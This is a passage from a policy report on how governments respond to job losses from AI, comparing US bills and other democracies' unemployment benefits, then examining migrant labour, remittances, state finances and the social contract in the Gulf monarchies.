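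The tax rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and unions for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care for children and old people. This is absorption, which American governments have used before. The Works Progress Administration, which the new agency's name echoes, employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943. If one in ten of Goldman's 15 million needed a public job costing $60,000 a year, the program would cost $90 billion a year.

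Casar also wants the tax to discourage automation, and says it would offset a tax break for companies that automate jobs. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) gives this some support. It estimates that the US taxed labor at an effective rate of at least 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. A tax on AI would narrow that gap, but it would also make AI more expensive for firms that use it without laying anyone off.

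Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax big technology companies and create an AI Horizon Fund for training, apprenticeships, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, Senator Kelly's office (2026) quotes supporters including the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, thinks the national service jobs could give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. This is one of the few main proposals aimed at people who can't get a first job.

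| Bill | Main response | When help would increase | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hawley's reporting bill | Information | Not applicable | Companies bear the cost of reporting |
| Wyden's bill | Compensation | When unemployment is high, up to the 8.5% threshold | Federal government for extended benefits; a separate tax on data centers would fund worker assistance |
| Casar's bill | Absorption, with mild steering through the tax | As unemployment rises | Large AI companies, and some firms using open-weight models |
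| Kelly's bill | Compensation and some absorption | Through the new fund's programs | Large technology companies |

Congress had not acted on these proposals when it turned to the midterms. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) reported that both chambers would meet only briefly in September before the campaign. The outgoing Congress was still able to legislate after the election, when it passed a law on permits for construction projects, according to *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026).

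Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, which should at least get these bills a hearing. The bills would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances in the new Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could combine to limit technology companies and slow AI down, or moderates in both parties could work together to speed up its adoption. The think tank prefers the second. Either alliance might support some help for displaced workers, but only the first would be likely to consider steering.

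### What other democracies provide

Most other rich democracies have had less need to create a benefit for workers who lose their jobs to AI because their existing benefits are larger. The table compares four countries with different welfare systems.

| Country | Ordinary benefit after losing a job | Other help relevant to AI | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 80% of pay up to a cap, falling to 65%, for up to 300 benefit days | Paid study for mid-career workers, up to 44 weeks | Unions and employers, with state funding |
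| Germany | 60% of take-home pay, or 67% for parents, usually for up to 12 months | Wage replacement while workers retrain at a company undergoing major change | Employers with unions or works councils |
| United Kingdom | £92.05 a week for up to six months (2025 rate) | AI courses and a government unit on the future of work | Central government, with companies providing courses |
| South Korea | 60% of pay up to a low cap, for about four to nine months | State-funded digital and AI training | Central government, with unions bargaining at large companies |

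Sweden's paid study scheme began in 2022 as part of a bargain that gave employers looser rules on dismissal and unions state-funded support for workers who want to change careers. Workers can use it before losing a job, so an accountant who expects to lose work to AI could retrain while still employed. As with the job security councils, neither side designed the scheme with AI in mind.

Germany's retraining benefit, introduced in 2024, also starts before dismissal. To qualify, a company usually has to show that at least a fifth of its staff need new skills because of structural change, and it must have an agreement with a union or its works council, the body employees elect to represent them. Works councils can also negotiate compensation when a company makes large job cuts, and since 2021 they have had the right to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. These powers give employees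 some influence over how a company introduces AI, although they generally can't veto it. Workers at small firms, which often have no works council, are less likely to benefit.

The European Union has a fund for displaced workers that has explicitly covered job losses from automation since 2021. A government can normally apply when a company or sector lays off at least 200 workers. Like the American layoff notices, this rule works better for a factory closure than for a thousand small firms that each need one fewer bookkeeper.

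British benefits are closer to American ones. Six months of the standard unemployment payment comes to about £2,400, though people with little money can also claim means-tested benefits. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2025), a research institute, reports that the government plans to replace this payment with unemployment insurance at a higher rate, which was £140.55 a week at the time. Its *Options for unemployment insurance* (2025) estimates that a six-month version would save money unless more than 90% of eligible people claimed it. The savings would come from a time limit on benefits that many people with health conditions can now claim indefinitely. The reform is a general welfare measure, though it may also help people displaced by AI. In January 2026, the government also announced a unit to study AI and work, and a goal of giving 10 million workers AI training by 2030.

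South Korea has argued more openly about steering. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union said it would not let a single humanoid robot into the company's factories without an agreement. President Lee Jae-myung, who belongs to the more pro-union of the country's two main parties, responded that society could not avoid the change and compared the union's resistance to machine-breaking in an earlier age. Instead of steering, he talked of compensating people by securing their basic living standards.

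### One year without work

How much these differences matter depends on how long someone is out of work. The figures below are for a single worker without children who earns the average wage (about $70,000 in the United States and €52,000 in Germany), loses a job to AI and receives no severance pay. They apply official benefit rules and use rounded estimates of tax.

| | Florida | Massachusetts | Germany |
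|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-home pay for a year | $58,000 | $55,000 | €33,000 |
| Benefit rule | At most $275 a week | Half of weekly pay, up to a cap | 60% of take-home pay |
| How long it lasts | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 12 months |
| Benefits after tax if jobless all year | $3,300 | $16,700 | €20,000 |
| Share of normal take-home pay | 6% | 30% | 60% |

The German worker gets about ten times as large a share of normal pay as the worker in Florida. The gap between Florida and Massachusetts is also large, although both states are in the same democracy. The American worker might also get some food aid but could lose health insurance along with the job, whereas the German unemployment system pays for continued coverage.

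By contrast, a worker who found an equally good job after three months would have a total income for the year of around 80% of normal in Florida and roughly 90% in both Massachusetts and Germany. American benefits work tolerably well for someone moving between two similar jobs, but badly for someone whose occupation is disappearing and who needs time to learn another. Long spells are common even without AI. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies report, only 53% of British workers who lose their jobs find another within 12 months.

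None of these benefits makes up for a lower wage in the next job. A designer who spends a year on German benefits and then takes a job at half the old salary will lose more income in the new job than during the year on benefits.

### Do elections explain what governments have done?

If procedural legitimacy shapes how states respond to AI job loss, democracies should wait until voters feel the loss and then prefer compensation to steering. Their actions by the end of 2026 partly fit this prediction.

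The timing of the American bills suggests that elections matter. The earlier bills focused on data and training, and the proposals for large taxes and benefits came in the three months before the midterms. Wyden published the draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act eleven days before the election. Blake cites an October AP-NORC poll in which nearly 80% of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Candidates could respond to that concern by introducing a bill, which carries little political risk, especially when its sponsors know it can't pass yet.

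The institutions each country built earlier are a better explanation than elections for why the resulting laws differ so much. Swedes, Germans, Britons and Americans can all vote out their governments, but only some of them can expect much income after six months without work. Germany can pay people displaced by AI through its existing insurance system without the government doing anything new. A country with limited benefits has to pass a new law, and some of the people who would gain from it don't know yet that they will need it.

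Unions are a large part of this difference. In Sweden and Denmark, unemployment insurance runs through funds with close ties to unions, which gives people a reason to join a union. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes something similar for the United States, where union membership is at a historic low. Unions would run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also put them in contact with workers they could organize. Employers who oppose unions would have two reasons to fight the proposal.

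India is an exception to democracies' preference for compensating workers. Its transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 that the government would not allow driverless cars because they would take away drivers' jobs, and he repeated the promise in 2023. There were no driverless taxis on Indian roads for drivers to protest about, which counts against the idea that democracies steer technology only under pressure. Most Indian workers have no unemployment insurance, so steering may be the only protection their government can realistically promise. If so, a state's capacity to pay people may determine its response more than whether it holds elections.

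Another explanation for inaction is that too many people can block a law. The political scientist Ellen Immergut called opportunities to do so "veto points" in *Health Politics* (1992), which argued that Sweden adopted national health insurance more easily than Switzerland because Swiss opponents could force a referendum. An American bill has to get through committees in two chambers, usually win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and then survive a possible presidential veto. Congressional leaders can also decline to schedule a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing them to hold a vote on the two senators' AI bill.

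A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces few obstacles to passing laws, yet Britain too had mostly offered training and research. The comparison is rough, but removing the obstacles in Congress would not necessarily produce a generous law.

Lobbying probably affects which proposals advance, but its effect is hard to measure. Google has endorsed a series of bipartisan workforce bills, including eight more proposals in June 2026 that it said would help expand training and support workers. Training suits an AI company because it addresses job loss as a skills problem and doesn't restrict the company's product. Google's endorsement doesn't ensure that a bill passes, however. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, so industry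 wasn't its only opponent.

The simplest explanation is that few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. American unemployment is still low, and legislators rarely spend billions on a problem that their own expert witnesses describe as uncertain. The pandemic offers some evidence that the scale of job loss matters more than veto points, because Congress acted quickly in 2020 despite having the same veto points and the same patchy unemployment insurance system. On March 25, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to add $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extend them to gig workers. The next day, the Labor Department reported that 3.3 million people had claimed benefits in a single week, and the president signed the law on March 27.

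That law was temporary, and legislators expected most of the jobs to come back. Congress also passed it in response to a sudden shock that hit every state at once. The loss of factory jobs to Chinese imports was spread over more than a decade, and Congress never responded on a similar scale. If AI eliminates jobs at close to the current rate of 5,000 announced layoffs a month, the losses in any one week may never be alarming enough to make Congress act.

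## Whose jobs does AI threaten in the Gulf monarchies?

Foreigners do most of the work in the Gulf monarchies, so most of the people who lose jobs to AI there will probably be foreigners. But working citizens are more likely than working foreigners to have office jobs, where current AI can do the most. Whether citizens or foreigners lose their jobs matters to rulers because they can send foreigners home.

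### Two labor markets

In every Gulf monarchy, foreigners hold more than three-quarters of private-sector jobs. The table draws mainly on *GCC*, a statistical series from the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration, and Population (GLMM) programme. The private-sector shares are for 2024 and the government shares are for mid-2022, unless marked otherwise.

| Country | Foreigners' share of private-sector jobs | Share of working citizens in government jobs |
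|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 99% | 71%, or 83% with state companies (2021) |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 99% (2022) | Not published |
| Kuwait | 96% | 84% |
| Bahrain | 82% (2023) | 31% |
| Saudi Arabia | 80% | 42% |
| Oman | 78% | At most 44% |

The UAE publishes no foreign share, but GLMM lists about 60,000 Emiratis among the 5.2 million workers in private companies in 2022. The IMF reports that 56% of the Omani workforce is in the private sector. In Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, a surprisingly large share of working citizens appears to be in the private sector, partly because nationalization quotas have moved citizens into companies. But GLMM warns that the government figures may leave out soldiers and police.

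Domestic workers are a separate category. Saudi Arabia had 3.4 million of them in mid-2022, and it and the three other countries with figures recorded no citizens in these jobs. According to OER Live, households employed about 17% of all workers in the six countries in 2025.

### Who bears the loss under kafala

The kafala system, named after the Arabic word for sponsorship, ties a foreigner's residence to an employer. Sponsors have traditionally held workers' passports, and according to Migration Information Source, a worker who wanted to change jobs needed a "no-objection" certificate from the current employer. *The Future Job Market in the Gulf States*, a 2021 policy analysis from the Israeli institute INSS, says that losing a sponsor usually means expulsion.

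Several governments have since loosened these rules. Bahrain and the UAE no longer require the certificate, and the UAE offers a temporary visa to job seekers without a sponsor. These reforms mainly benefit skilled workers. A foreign engineer in Dubai may have time to look for another job, while many domestic and farm workers in the region remain tied to one employer.

Unemployment benefits in the Gulf often exclude expatriates (Naufal 2025, *Navigating the AI Revolution*). The UAE is an exception. Since 2023 it has required most private-sector employees, including foreigners, to buy unemployment insurance that pays 60% of their basic salary for up to three months. The insurance doesn't cover domestic workers, and payments stop if the recipient leaves the country.

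Gulf monarchies can easily shift the burden of AI job losses onto foreign workers. A Pakistani clerk who loses a job to software in Riyadh may have to leave the country and never had a vote there, whereas an American clerk dismissed at home can stay, may claim benefits and can vote against the government. Foreign workers in the Gulf also don't usually belong to unions and have little power to lobby, according to the political economist Steffen Hertog (Hertog, in *The future of migrant work in the GCC*).

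The pandemic gave governments a chance to shift costs in this way. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, the number of foreigners working in Kuwait's private sector fell by 17%, while the number of Kuwaitis fell by about 1%. In Saudi Arabia, the number of foreigners fell by 4% while the number of Saudis rose by 12%. Gulf governments gave households and companies considerable aid, but INSS reports that it did not reach migrant workers. Closed borders account for part of the contrast in employment, because employers could not replace foreigners who would have gone home anyway.

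Employers can also bring foreigners back when they need them. Saudi Arabia's private sector had about 8.5 million foreign workers in 2016, 6.2 million in 2021 and 9.4 million in 2024, though changes in the official sources make the comparison approximate. AI had little to do with these swings. Across the six countries, the number of foreign workers grew about twice as fast as the number of working citizens between 2021 and 2025, so AI was evidently not yet displacing migrants on a large scale.

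### What the older estimates can show

The best-known figure on automation in the Gulf comes from a 2018 study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found, as Hertog reports, that more than 93% of the labor-saving potential of automation in the UAE lay in jobs held by expatriates. But foreigners probably held more than nine in ten jobs in the UAE, so they would have had roughly that share of the potential even if their jobs were no easier to automate than Emiratis'. The figure therefore doesn't show that Emiratis' jobs are safer from automation. The study also came out years before generative AI, when the obvious candidates for automation were routine and physical tasks.

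*Adapting to Change*, Cote's study of Saudi Arabia for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, gives more detail on the differences between groups. It combined the Saudi labor force survey with automation scores that Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne first published in 2013, and found that about 47% of jobs overall were exposed to automation.

| Group | Where many of them work | Estimated exposure of that work |
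|---|---|---|
| Saudi men | Managerial and specialist roles (33%) | 31% for managers |
| Saudi women | Administrative and clerical roles (30%); education and health (34%) | Over half for clerical roles; 20% for education and 25% for health |
| Foreign men | Lower-skilled occupations (66%) | 62% for construction |
| Foreign women | Lower-skilled occupations (80%), mainly domestic work | 68% for domestic work |

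The study shows that citizens don't all face the same risk. Quotas helped many Saudi women find work, but a large share of that work is clerical. This finding depends on where people work, so it should be more reliable than the scores.

However, the survey sorts workers into only ten broad groups, which mix very different jobs, such as schoolteachers and accountants under "Professionals". If Saudis in that group mostly teach and foreigners mostly keep accounts, the group's average score would be wrong for both. Cote acknowledges that the groups allow only a general view, but assumes that people in the same occupation do similar work everywhere. That may be less true in the Gulf, where cheap labor lets employers divide a job among several people.

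The scores are also out of date. AI can now draft a contract but can't clean a bathroom, so the ranking of which workers are most at risk has changed.

### What generative AI changes

In *The Emerging 'Hybrid Professional'*, Dawoud and Habashy (2026) analyzed 23,739 job advertisements in the UAE from June and July 2025. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to divide each job into tasks and judge which ones AI could do. They then scored each job from 0 to 100, giving core tasks the most weight. Three labor market experts checked a sample and agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

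Clerical workers scored 54 on average, and general office clerks 73. Managers scored 23, drivers 10 and cleaners 7. Cote's study, which uses a different scale, ranked domestic work among the most exposed occupations, but cleaning is among the least exposed in the new scores. Scores also vary widely within broad groups. Among professionals, for example, teachers scored 11 and business and administration professionals 36.

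Dawoud and Habashy argue that expatriates hold most of the jobs exposed to AI, so the UAE could use automation to reduce its reliance on foreign labor without much disruption for citizens. They can't test this with their data, because the index doesn't record who holds each job. The data also underrepresent low-skilled jobs, which employers often fill through agencies. Dawoud and Habashy also warn that the government has been pushing Emiratis toward the administrative jobs that AI is most likely to take over.

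In Qatar, 93% of Qatari workers are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 33% of foreign workers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*, a paper for the IMF (Yuan, 2025). Exposure means only that AI could affect the work. AI is likely to help workers in some exposed jobs, such as engineering, and to replace them in others. Yuan puts 35% of the exposed jobs held by Qataris in the second group. These jobs are mainly clerical, and the public sector employs more than 80% of Qatari clerks.

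Yuan doesn't give the equivalent figure for foreigners, but we can estimate it. Across the whole workforce, 37% are exposed to AI, and it is likely to help just over three-quarters of them. That leaves about 9% of all workers in jobs that AI could replace. The table divides this 9% by nationality, using 2021 workforce numbers.

| | Qataris | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 116,000 | 1.9 million |
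| In jobs exposed to AI | 93% | 33% |
| In jobs AI could replace | 33% | About 8% |
| Number in jobs AI could replace | 38,000 | About 150,000 |

A Qatari worker is therefore about four times as likely as a foreign one to have a job that AI could replace, yet about four in five workers in such jobs are foreigners. Someone could use the same data to argue that AI mainly threatens migrants or mainly threatens citizens. The 33% figure for Qataris matters more for the legitimacy bargain, because the government made its promise to them.

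These numbers are rough and may be too low for both groups. Yuan's method comes from research published in 2021 and 2023, and it counts managers, professionals and technicians as workers AI will mostly help. AI can now write software and do research, so some of them are at greater risk than the method assumes. Since almost all Qataris have exposed jobs and only a third of foreigners do, correcting this would probably make citizens look even more vulnerable.

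However, a Qatari clerk whose tasks AI can do won't necessarily lose their job. The state employs most of these clerks and can keep paying them as long as it has the money. A private company is more likely to dismiss people it doesn't need.

Young citizens looking for a first job have less protection. Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* predicts that AI will affect junior and mid-level office jobs most. Expatriates hold most of these jobs now, but young Saudis and Emiratis are training for them. The article estimates that AI will eliminate 400,000 to 700,000 jobs in the six countries by 2030 and create 1 million to 1.3 million. These estimates deserve little weight because they rest largely on interviews with executives, and the article's figures for current jobs don't add up. It says that citizens hold 85% of 12 million government jobs, which would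 be more than 10 million people, but puts the total number of working citizens at about 6 million.

There is also a limit to how many job losses a government can shift onto foreigners within each occupation. Suppose a bank in Riyadh employs 100 clerks, of whom 30 are Saudi. If AI lets the bank manage with 40, the government can insist that it keep all 30 Saudis and dismiss only foreigners. If the bank needs only 20, it will have ten more Saudis than it needs even after dismissing every foreign clerk. The presence of foreign workers therefore protects citizens less as AI becomes able to do more of the job.

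### Does cheap labor delay automation?

Even if AI can do a job, hiring a person may be cheaper. Hertog argues that the supply of low-paid migrants has made Gulf companies slow to adopt technology. For decades they grew by hiring more people instead of making each worker more productive. In the UAE, pay accounted for only 32% of economic output outside government and oil in 2012, compared with 60% or more of the whole economy in many other countries. A company has less to gain from replacing workers when wages are a small part of its costs.

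Customers' preferences may also slow automation. Hertog notes that Gulf shops and hotels often seem overstaffed, but that people may like having someone pack their groceries or carry their luggage.

Nationalization quotas have the opposite effect. A citizen usually costs more to employ than a foreigner, so a company that has to hire citizens has more reason to automate. Suppose software can replace one worker for $10,000 a year. It wouldn't pay to replace a foreigner who costs $8,000, but it would pay to replace a citizen who costs $20,000. The quota may prevent the company from dismissing the citizen, but the company can still use the software instead of hiring more staff.

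A company can also use automation to meet the quota. If 20% of employees must be citizens, a firm with 100 employees needs 20 citizens. If it replaces 40 foreigners with software, it needs only 12 citizens among its remaining 60 employees. A percentage quota therefore protects citizens' share of the jobs but doesn't guarantee the number of jobs. Hertog describes a similar possibility, in which companies reach the required share more easily by replacing many less-skilled foreigners with a few who are good with technology.

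Hertog's argument, made before generative AI spread, now applies better to low-paid workers than to highly skilled ones. He points out that highly skilled migrants often cost as much in the Gulf as in a rich Western country. A company in Dubai therefore has about as much reason as one in London to replace a foreign financial analyst with AI. Low wages are more likely to protect cleaners and builders, but current AI mostly can't do their work anyway.

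Dawoud and Habashy expect robots to threaten manual jobs only over several decades. They may be underestimating the pace, since Chinese companies are already shipping thousands of humanoid robots. But a robot would have to be very cheap to compete with a Gulf construction worker, and someone would have to maintain it in the heat and dust. Hertog adds that construction in the region uses so little technology that much of the work would be fairly easy to automate if it paid. Higher fees on foreign workers could quickly make automation more attractive.

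### Following the loss to India

When a migrant loses a job, the family at home may lose its main income. More of the Gulf's migrant workers come from India than from any other country. INSS estimates that about 9 million Indians worked there in 2018 and sent home about $40 billion a year, or roughly $4,400 each. In the financial year 2023–24, India received $119 billion in remittances, and the Reserve Bank of India found that about 38% of this, or around $45 billion, came from the Gulf monarchies.

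If AI eliminated one in ten of these jobs, and those workers had sent home average amounts, India would lose about $4.5 billion a year, or only a little over 0.1% of its economy. The loss could be smaller if the workers found other jobs abroad or at home.

The damage would be more serious in places that send many people to the Gulf. In Kerala, a state on India's southwest coast, a 2023 migration survey put remittances at about 23% of the state's net domestic product, and about four-fifths of its emigrants lived in the Gulf. If one in ten of the Gulf workers stopped sending money, and they had sent the average amount for emigrants, Kerala would lose remittances equal to nearly 2% of its output. Shops and builders that depend on migrants' families would also lose business.

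The effect on migrants' home countries also depends on which migrants lose their jobs. Office workers earn more than laborers and can usually afford to send more money home, but some have their families with them and spend much of their pay in the Gulf, while laborers generally leave their families behind. If AI first replaces bookkeepers and call center staff, Indian cities that train people for those jobs could suffer before villages that send construction workers. India might also lose some of the office work it does remotely for Gulf companies. Hertog reports that local banks have already moved back-office work abroad, and AI may now be able to do that work without an office in the Gulf or abroad.

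The Gulf governments would therefore pass part of the problem to India's elected government. A bookkeeper who returns from Dubai to Kerala may need work there and, unlike in Dubai, can vote. INSS notes that India's large diaspora gives it some leverage over the Gulf states but also makes it cautious, because a dispute could endanger its citizens' jobs. During the pandemic, some Gulf states sent workers home despite the extra burden on the workers' home countries. Egypt, which had about 5 million workers in the Gulf, objected, and some of those workers rioted.

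### Can Dubai do without its expatriates?

Foreigners in the Gulf are customers and tenants as well as workers. A company that replaces 50 accountants with software saves their salaries, but when the accountants leave the country, their landlords, their children's private schools and the restaurants near their office all lose money. One company doing this hardly affects its own sales, but if thousands do, each may lose its customers. The lower costs could help companies that export, but businesses such as Dubai's supermarkets depend on local residents.

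More than a million foreigners left Saudi Arabia between January 2017 and September 2018, after the government raised fees on them and their employers. INSS reports that the government later removed some of the fees because the departures had damaged the economy. The speed of the departures mattered as well as their number, since Saudis could not immediately do the jobs that foreigners had left. If AI could do those jobs, employers would have less trouble replacing the workers, but the economy would still lose the workers' spending.

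Dubai had a smaller test in 2026, when Iran attacked the UAE after American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February. The city's population fell by 61,000, or about 1.5%, at the height of the war (Christou, 2026, *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*). Home sales dropped markedly in May and June (Arcibal, 2026, *Demand for Dubai homes cools as Iran war drags on*). *Geopolitics tests Dubai property with hotels hardest hit* (MEED, 2026) reports that the disruption hurt housing and hotels in the second quarter, while offices and shops held firm.

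Dubai nonetheless had 157,000 more residents in August than at the start of the year. Employers in tourism and services had cut pay and laid off staff, but many foreigners had little choice about staying. Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026) quotes a Syrian woman who kept her job in Dubai despite a pay cut, and whose parents in Syria depended on the money she sent them.

These events are an unreliable preview of AI job loss because a war frightens away tourists and investors as well as residents. The World Bank had already cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Gulf monarchies to 1.3% in April (MEED's *World Bank slashes GCC growth forecast to 1.3%* (2026)). Rents on new leases were down 9% in November, according to Pereira's *Dubai tenants are moving out as new lease rents fall 9%*, even though the population had recovered by August. Pay cuts, new buildings or fear of more attacks could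 each have contributed. But the fall in rents suggests that landlords need tenants with good incomes, which a rising population doesn't guarantee.

AI could be a particular problem for Dubai's landlords because it threatens more of the foreign workers whose spending supports the city's consumer economy. Earlier cuts in foreign labor fell heavily on low-paid workers. A construction worker who shares a room in company housing and sends most of his pay home spends little in the city, while a marketing manager may rent a large apartment and pay school fees for two children. Citizens would feel some of the loss because many of them own rental property or businesses.

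Gulf governments have been trying to attract residents who don't depend on an employer. Since 2018 the UAE has offered renewable five- or ten-year "golden visas" to investors, entrepreneurs and people with special talents. Saudi Arabia sells permanent residency for 800,000 riyals (about $213,000). An investor can keep renting a villa after AI has replaced the staff of a local bank, and might have made money from the AI. But one investor doesn't rent as many homes as 50 bank employees, and people who can afford to live anywhere can easily leave.

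## Can the Gulf monarchies keep their promise of jobs and income to citizens?

Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates could probably afford to keep their citizens on the public payroll even if AI took over much of their work. Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain have far less money per citizen, and young people there lost the guarantee of a government job before AI became a threat.

Hertog (2023), in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*, traces the promise of jobs to the 1973 oil boom, after which most male citizens came to expect that they would eventually get a secure and reasonably well-paid government job. These states share far more of their wealth through government jobs than through any other channel. As populations grew and deficits persisted, the three states under more strain stopped expanding their payrolls. Young citizens now have to look for private-sector jobs, where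 they compete with low-paid migrants. In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog describes these young citizens as a new social class with political consequences.

### Money per citizen

The table gives rough figures per citizen from before the 2026 war with Iran. They are based on government budgets, mostly for 2024 and 2025, and common estimates of what the sovereign wealth funds own. Citizen counts are also approximate, especially in Qatar and the UAE.

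| Country | Citizens | Yearly oil and gas revenue per citizen | Sovereign fund assets per citizen | Yearly public wage bill per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 350,000 | $120,000 | $1.5 million | $53,000 |
| UAE | 1.1 million | No comparable figure | $1.8 million | No comparable figure |
| Kuwait | 1.55 million | $32,000 | $650,000 | $31,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.6 million | $10,000 | $47,000 | $8,000 |
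| Oman | 3 million | $7,000 | $18,000 | No comparable figure |
| Bahrain | 740,000 | $6,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 (2021) |

Kuwait and Saudi Arabia differ much more in savings than in oil income. Per citizen, Kuwait receives about three times as much oil revenue as Saudi Arabia and has about 14 times as much in its sovereign fund. Kuwait's fund could pay for all government spending for about 12 years with no other revenue, while Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) could do so for little more than two. In practice the PIF would run out sooner, because it has put much of its money into domestic projects that would be hard to sell.

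These averages hide differences. Abu Dhabi owns most of the UAE's fund assets, so citizens of the poorer emirates depend on its generosity. Qatar's wage bill includes many foreign employees. Kuwait's wage bill uses up nearly all its oil revenue, and the law restricts withdrawals from the savings set aside for future generations, so the country can run a budget deficit every year despite being extremely rich.

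### What the war did to revenue

The war that began on February 28, 2026 nearly halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil supply and a quarter of its liquefied natural gas trade normally pass through the strait (IMF, 2026). The IMF estimated that attacks and precautionary shutdowns cut the Gulf monarchies' oil output by 13 million barrels a day, according to Muscat Daily.

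For a while, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz partly reversed the ranking of rich and strained Gulf states, because access to the open sea mattered more than financial reserves. IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026) gives forecasts of a 16.7% fall in output for Kuwait, 15.6% for Qatar and 11.3% for Bahrain. Oman's ports lie outside the strait, so it could sell its oil at the higher wartime price. It had also carried out economic reforms before the war, according to Sergie's *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* (2026).

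The IMF expects a sharp recovery in 2027 if hostilities end (Nagraj, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*, 2026). This forecast assumes that the strait will begin to reopen in March 2027 and approach normal conditions by October (EconoTimes, *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters*, 2026). Kuwait and Qatar can draw on their savings until then, but Bahrain has large debts and has needed its neighbors' help before, including a $10 billion support package agreed in 2018.

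Saudi Arabia sent oil by pipeline to its Red Sea ports. In July the IMF (2026) reported that higher prices had more than made up for lower export volumes, and expected the budget deficit to fall from 5.8% of GDP in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026. By November the government expected 4.9%, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*, explains that revenue was above prewar estimates but spending was set to rise faster. The Red Sea route is not entirely safe either, since Yemen's Houthis were firing missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia in November.

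The Saudi government plans to cut spending by about 3% in 2027, to 1.39 trillion riyals ($371 billion), while spending slightly more on the military. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that cuts in utility subsidies will offset a 31% rise in financing costs. Cheap electricity is part of what Saudi citizens get from the state, so some of the money that funded their benefits will in effect go to interest on the debt.

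Saudi Arabia still has large reserves. Its central bank held net foreign assets of $488 billion at the end of May 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Forecasts Saudi Economy to Grow 5.5% in 2027*. But that money also supports the riyal's fixed exchange rate with the dollar, so the government can't spend much of it on salaries without putting the currency at risk.

### What the rulers did in 2011

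The Arab Spring offers the clearest evidence of how Gulf rulers respond to fear of unrest. In February and March 2011, after uprisings had removed the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending over several years, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. The package included 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, half a million homes, and a minimum wage for public employees. The government also introduced a monthly allowance of 2,000 riyals ($533) for jobseekers.

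The other monarchies made similar offers. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. Oman promised 50,000 jobs, and Qatar raised the basic pay of civilian public employees by 60%, although it had seen no significant protests. The richer monarchies pledged Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each. In Bahrain, where protesters wanted political change as well as jobs, the government offered each family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) and then crushed the uprising with help from Saudi and Emirati forces.

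A Gulf ruler who feared unrest over AI would therefore probably start by offering jobs and money, and might use force at the same time. Hertog notes that most public demonstrations in the Gulf have had economic motives, and that protesters have typically demanded government jobs or help finding better private-sector ones. Citizens who lose work to AI would be making demands that their governments have often met.

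But circumstances in 2011 were unusually favorable. Oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the next three years, and the rulers could reasonably expect the danger to pass. Job loss from AI might be permanent and might come when oil is cheap. A one-time grant would do little for someone whose occupation had disappeared.

The rulers have also broken parts of the bargain without losing power. Al Hussein and Alhussein (2021), in *The Social Contract and Post-Oil Dilemma in Saudi Arabia and the UAE*, describe how Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% in 2020 and planned to privatize parts of 16 sectors, which left public employees worried about their jobs. Hvidt (2019), in *The Gulf state / Dubai is the 'social contract' changing?*, notes that rentier state theories predict instability when the social contract breaks, but that experience in the Gulf had not confirmed this.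 However, the cuts so far have been gradual, and the region has not yet seen many citizens lose their incomes at once.

### The tools they already have

Gulf governments could respond to job losses with the five kinds of support they already give citizens, but each has a different weakness if AI causes the losses.

| Tool | Example | Weakness against AI job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public hiring | The 60,000 security jobs Saudi Arabia created in 2011 | Adds to the wage bill for decades |
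| Nationalization quotas | Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat program | Companies bear the cost, and a percentage quota doesn't fix the number of jobs |
| Wage subsidies | The UAE's Nafis program, which tops up the pay of Emiratis in private companies | The citizen must first have a private job |
| Unemployment insurance | Saudi Arabia's SANED, which replaces 60% and later 50% of wages for up to a year | Runs out, and excludes people who have never worked |
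| Cash grants | Saudi Arabia's Citizen's Account, which compensates poorer households for higher energy prices and taxes | Provides income but no status or occupation |

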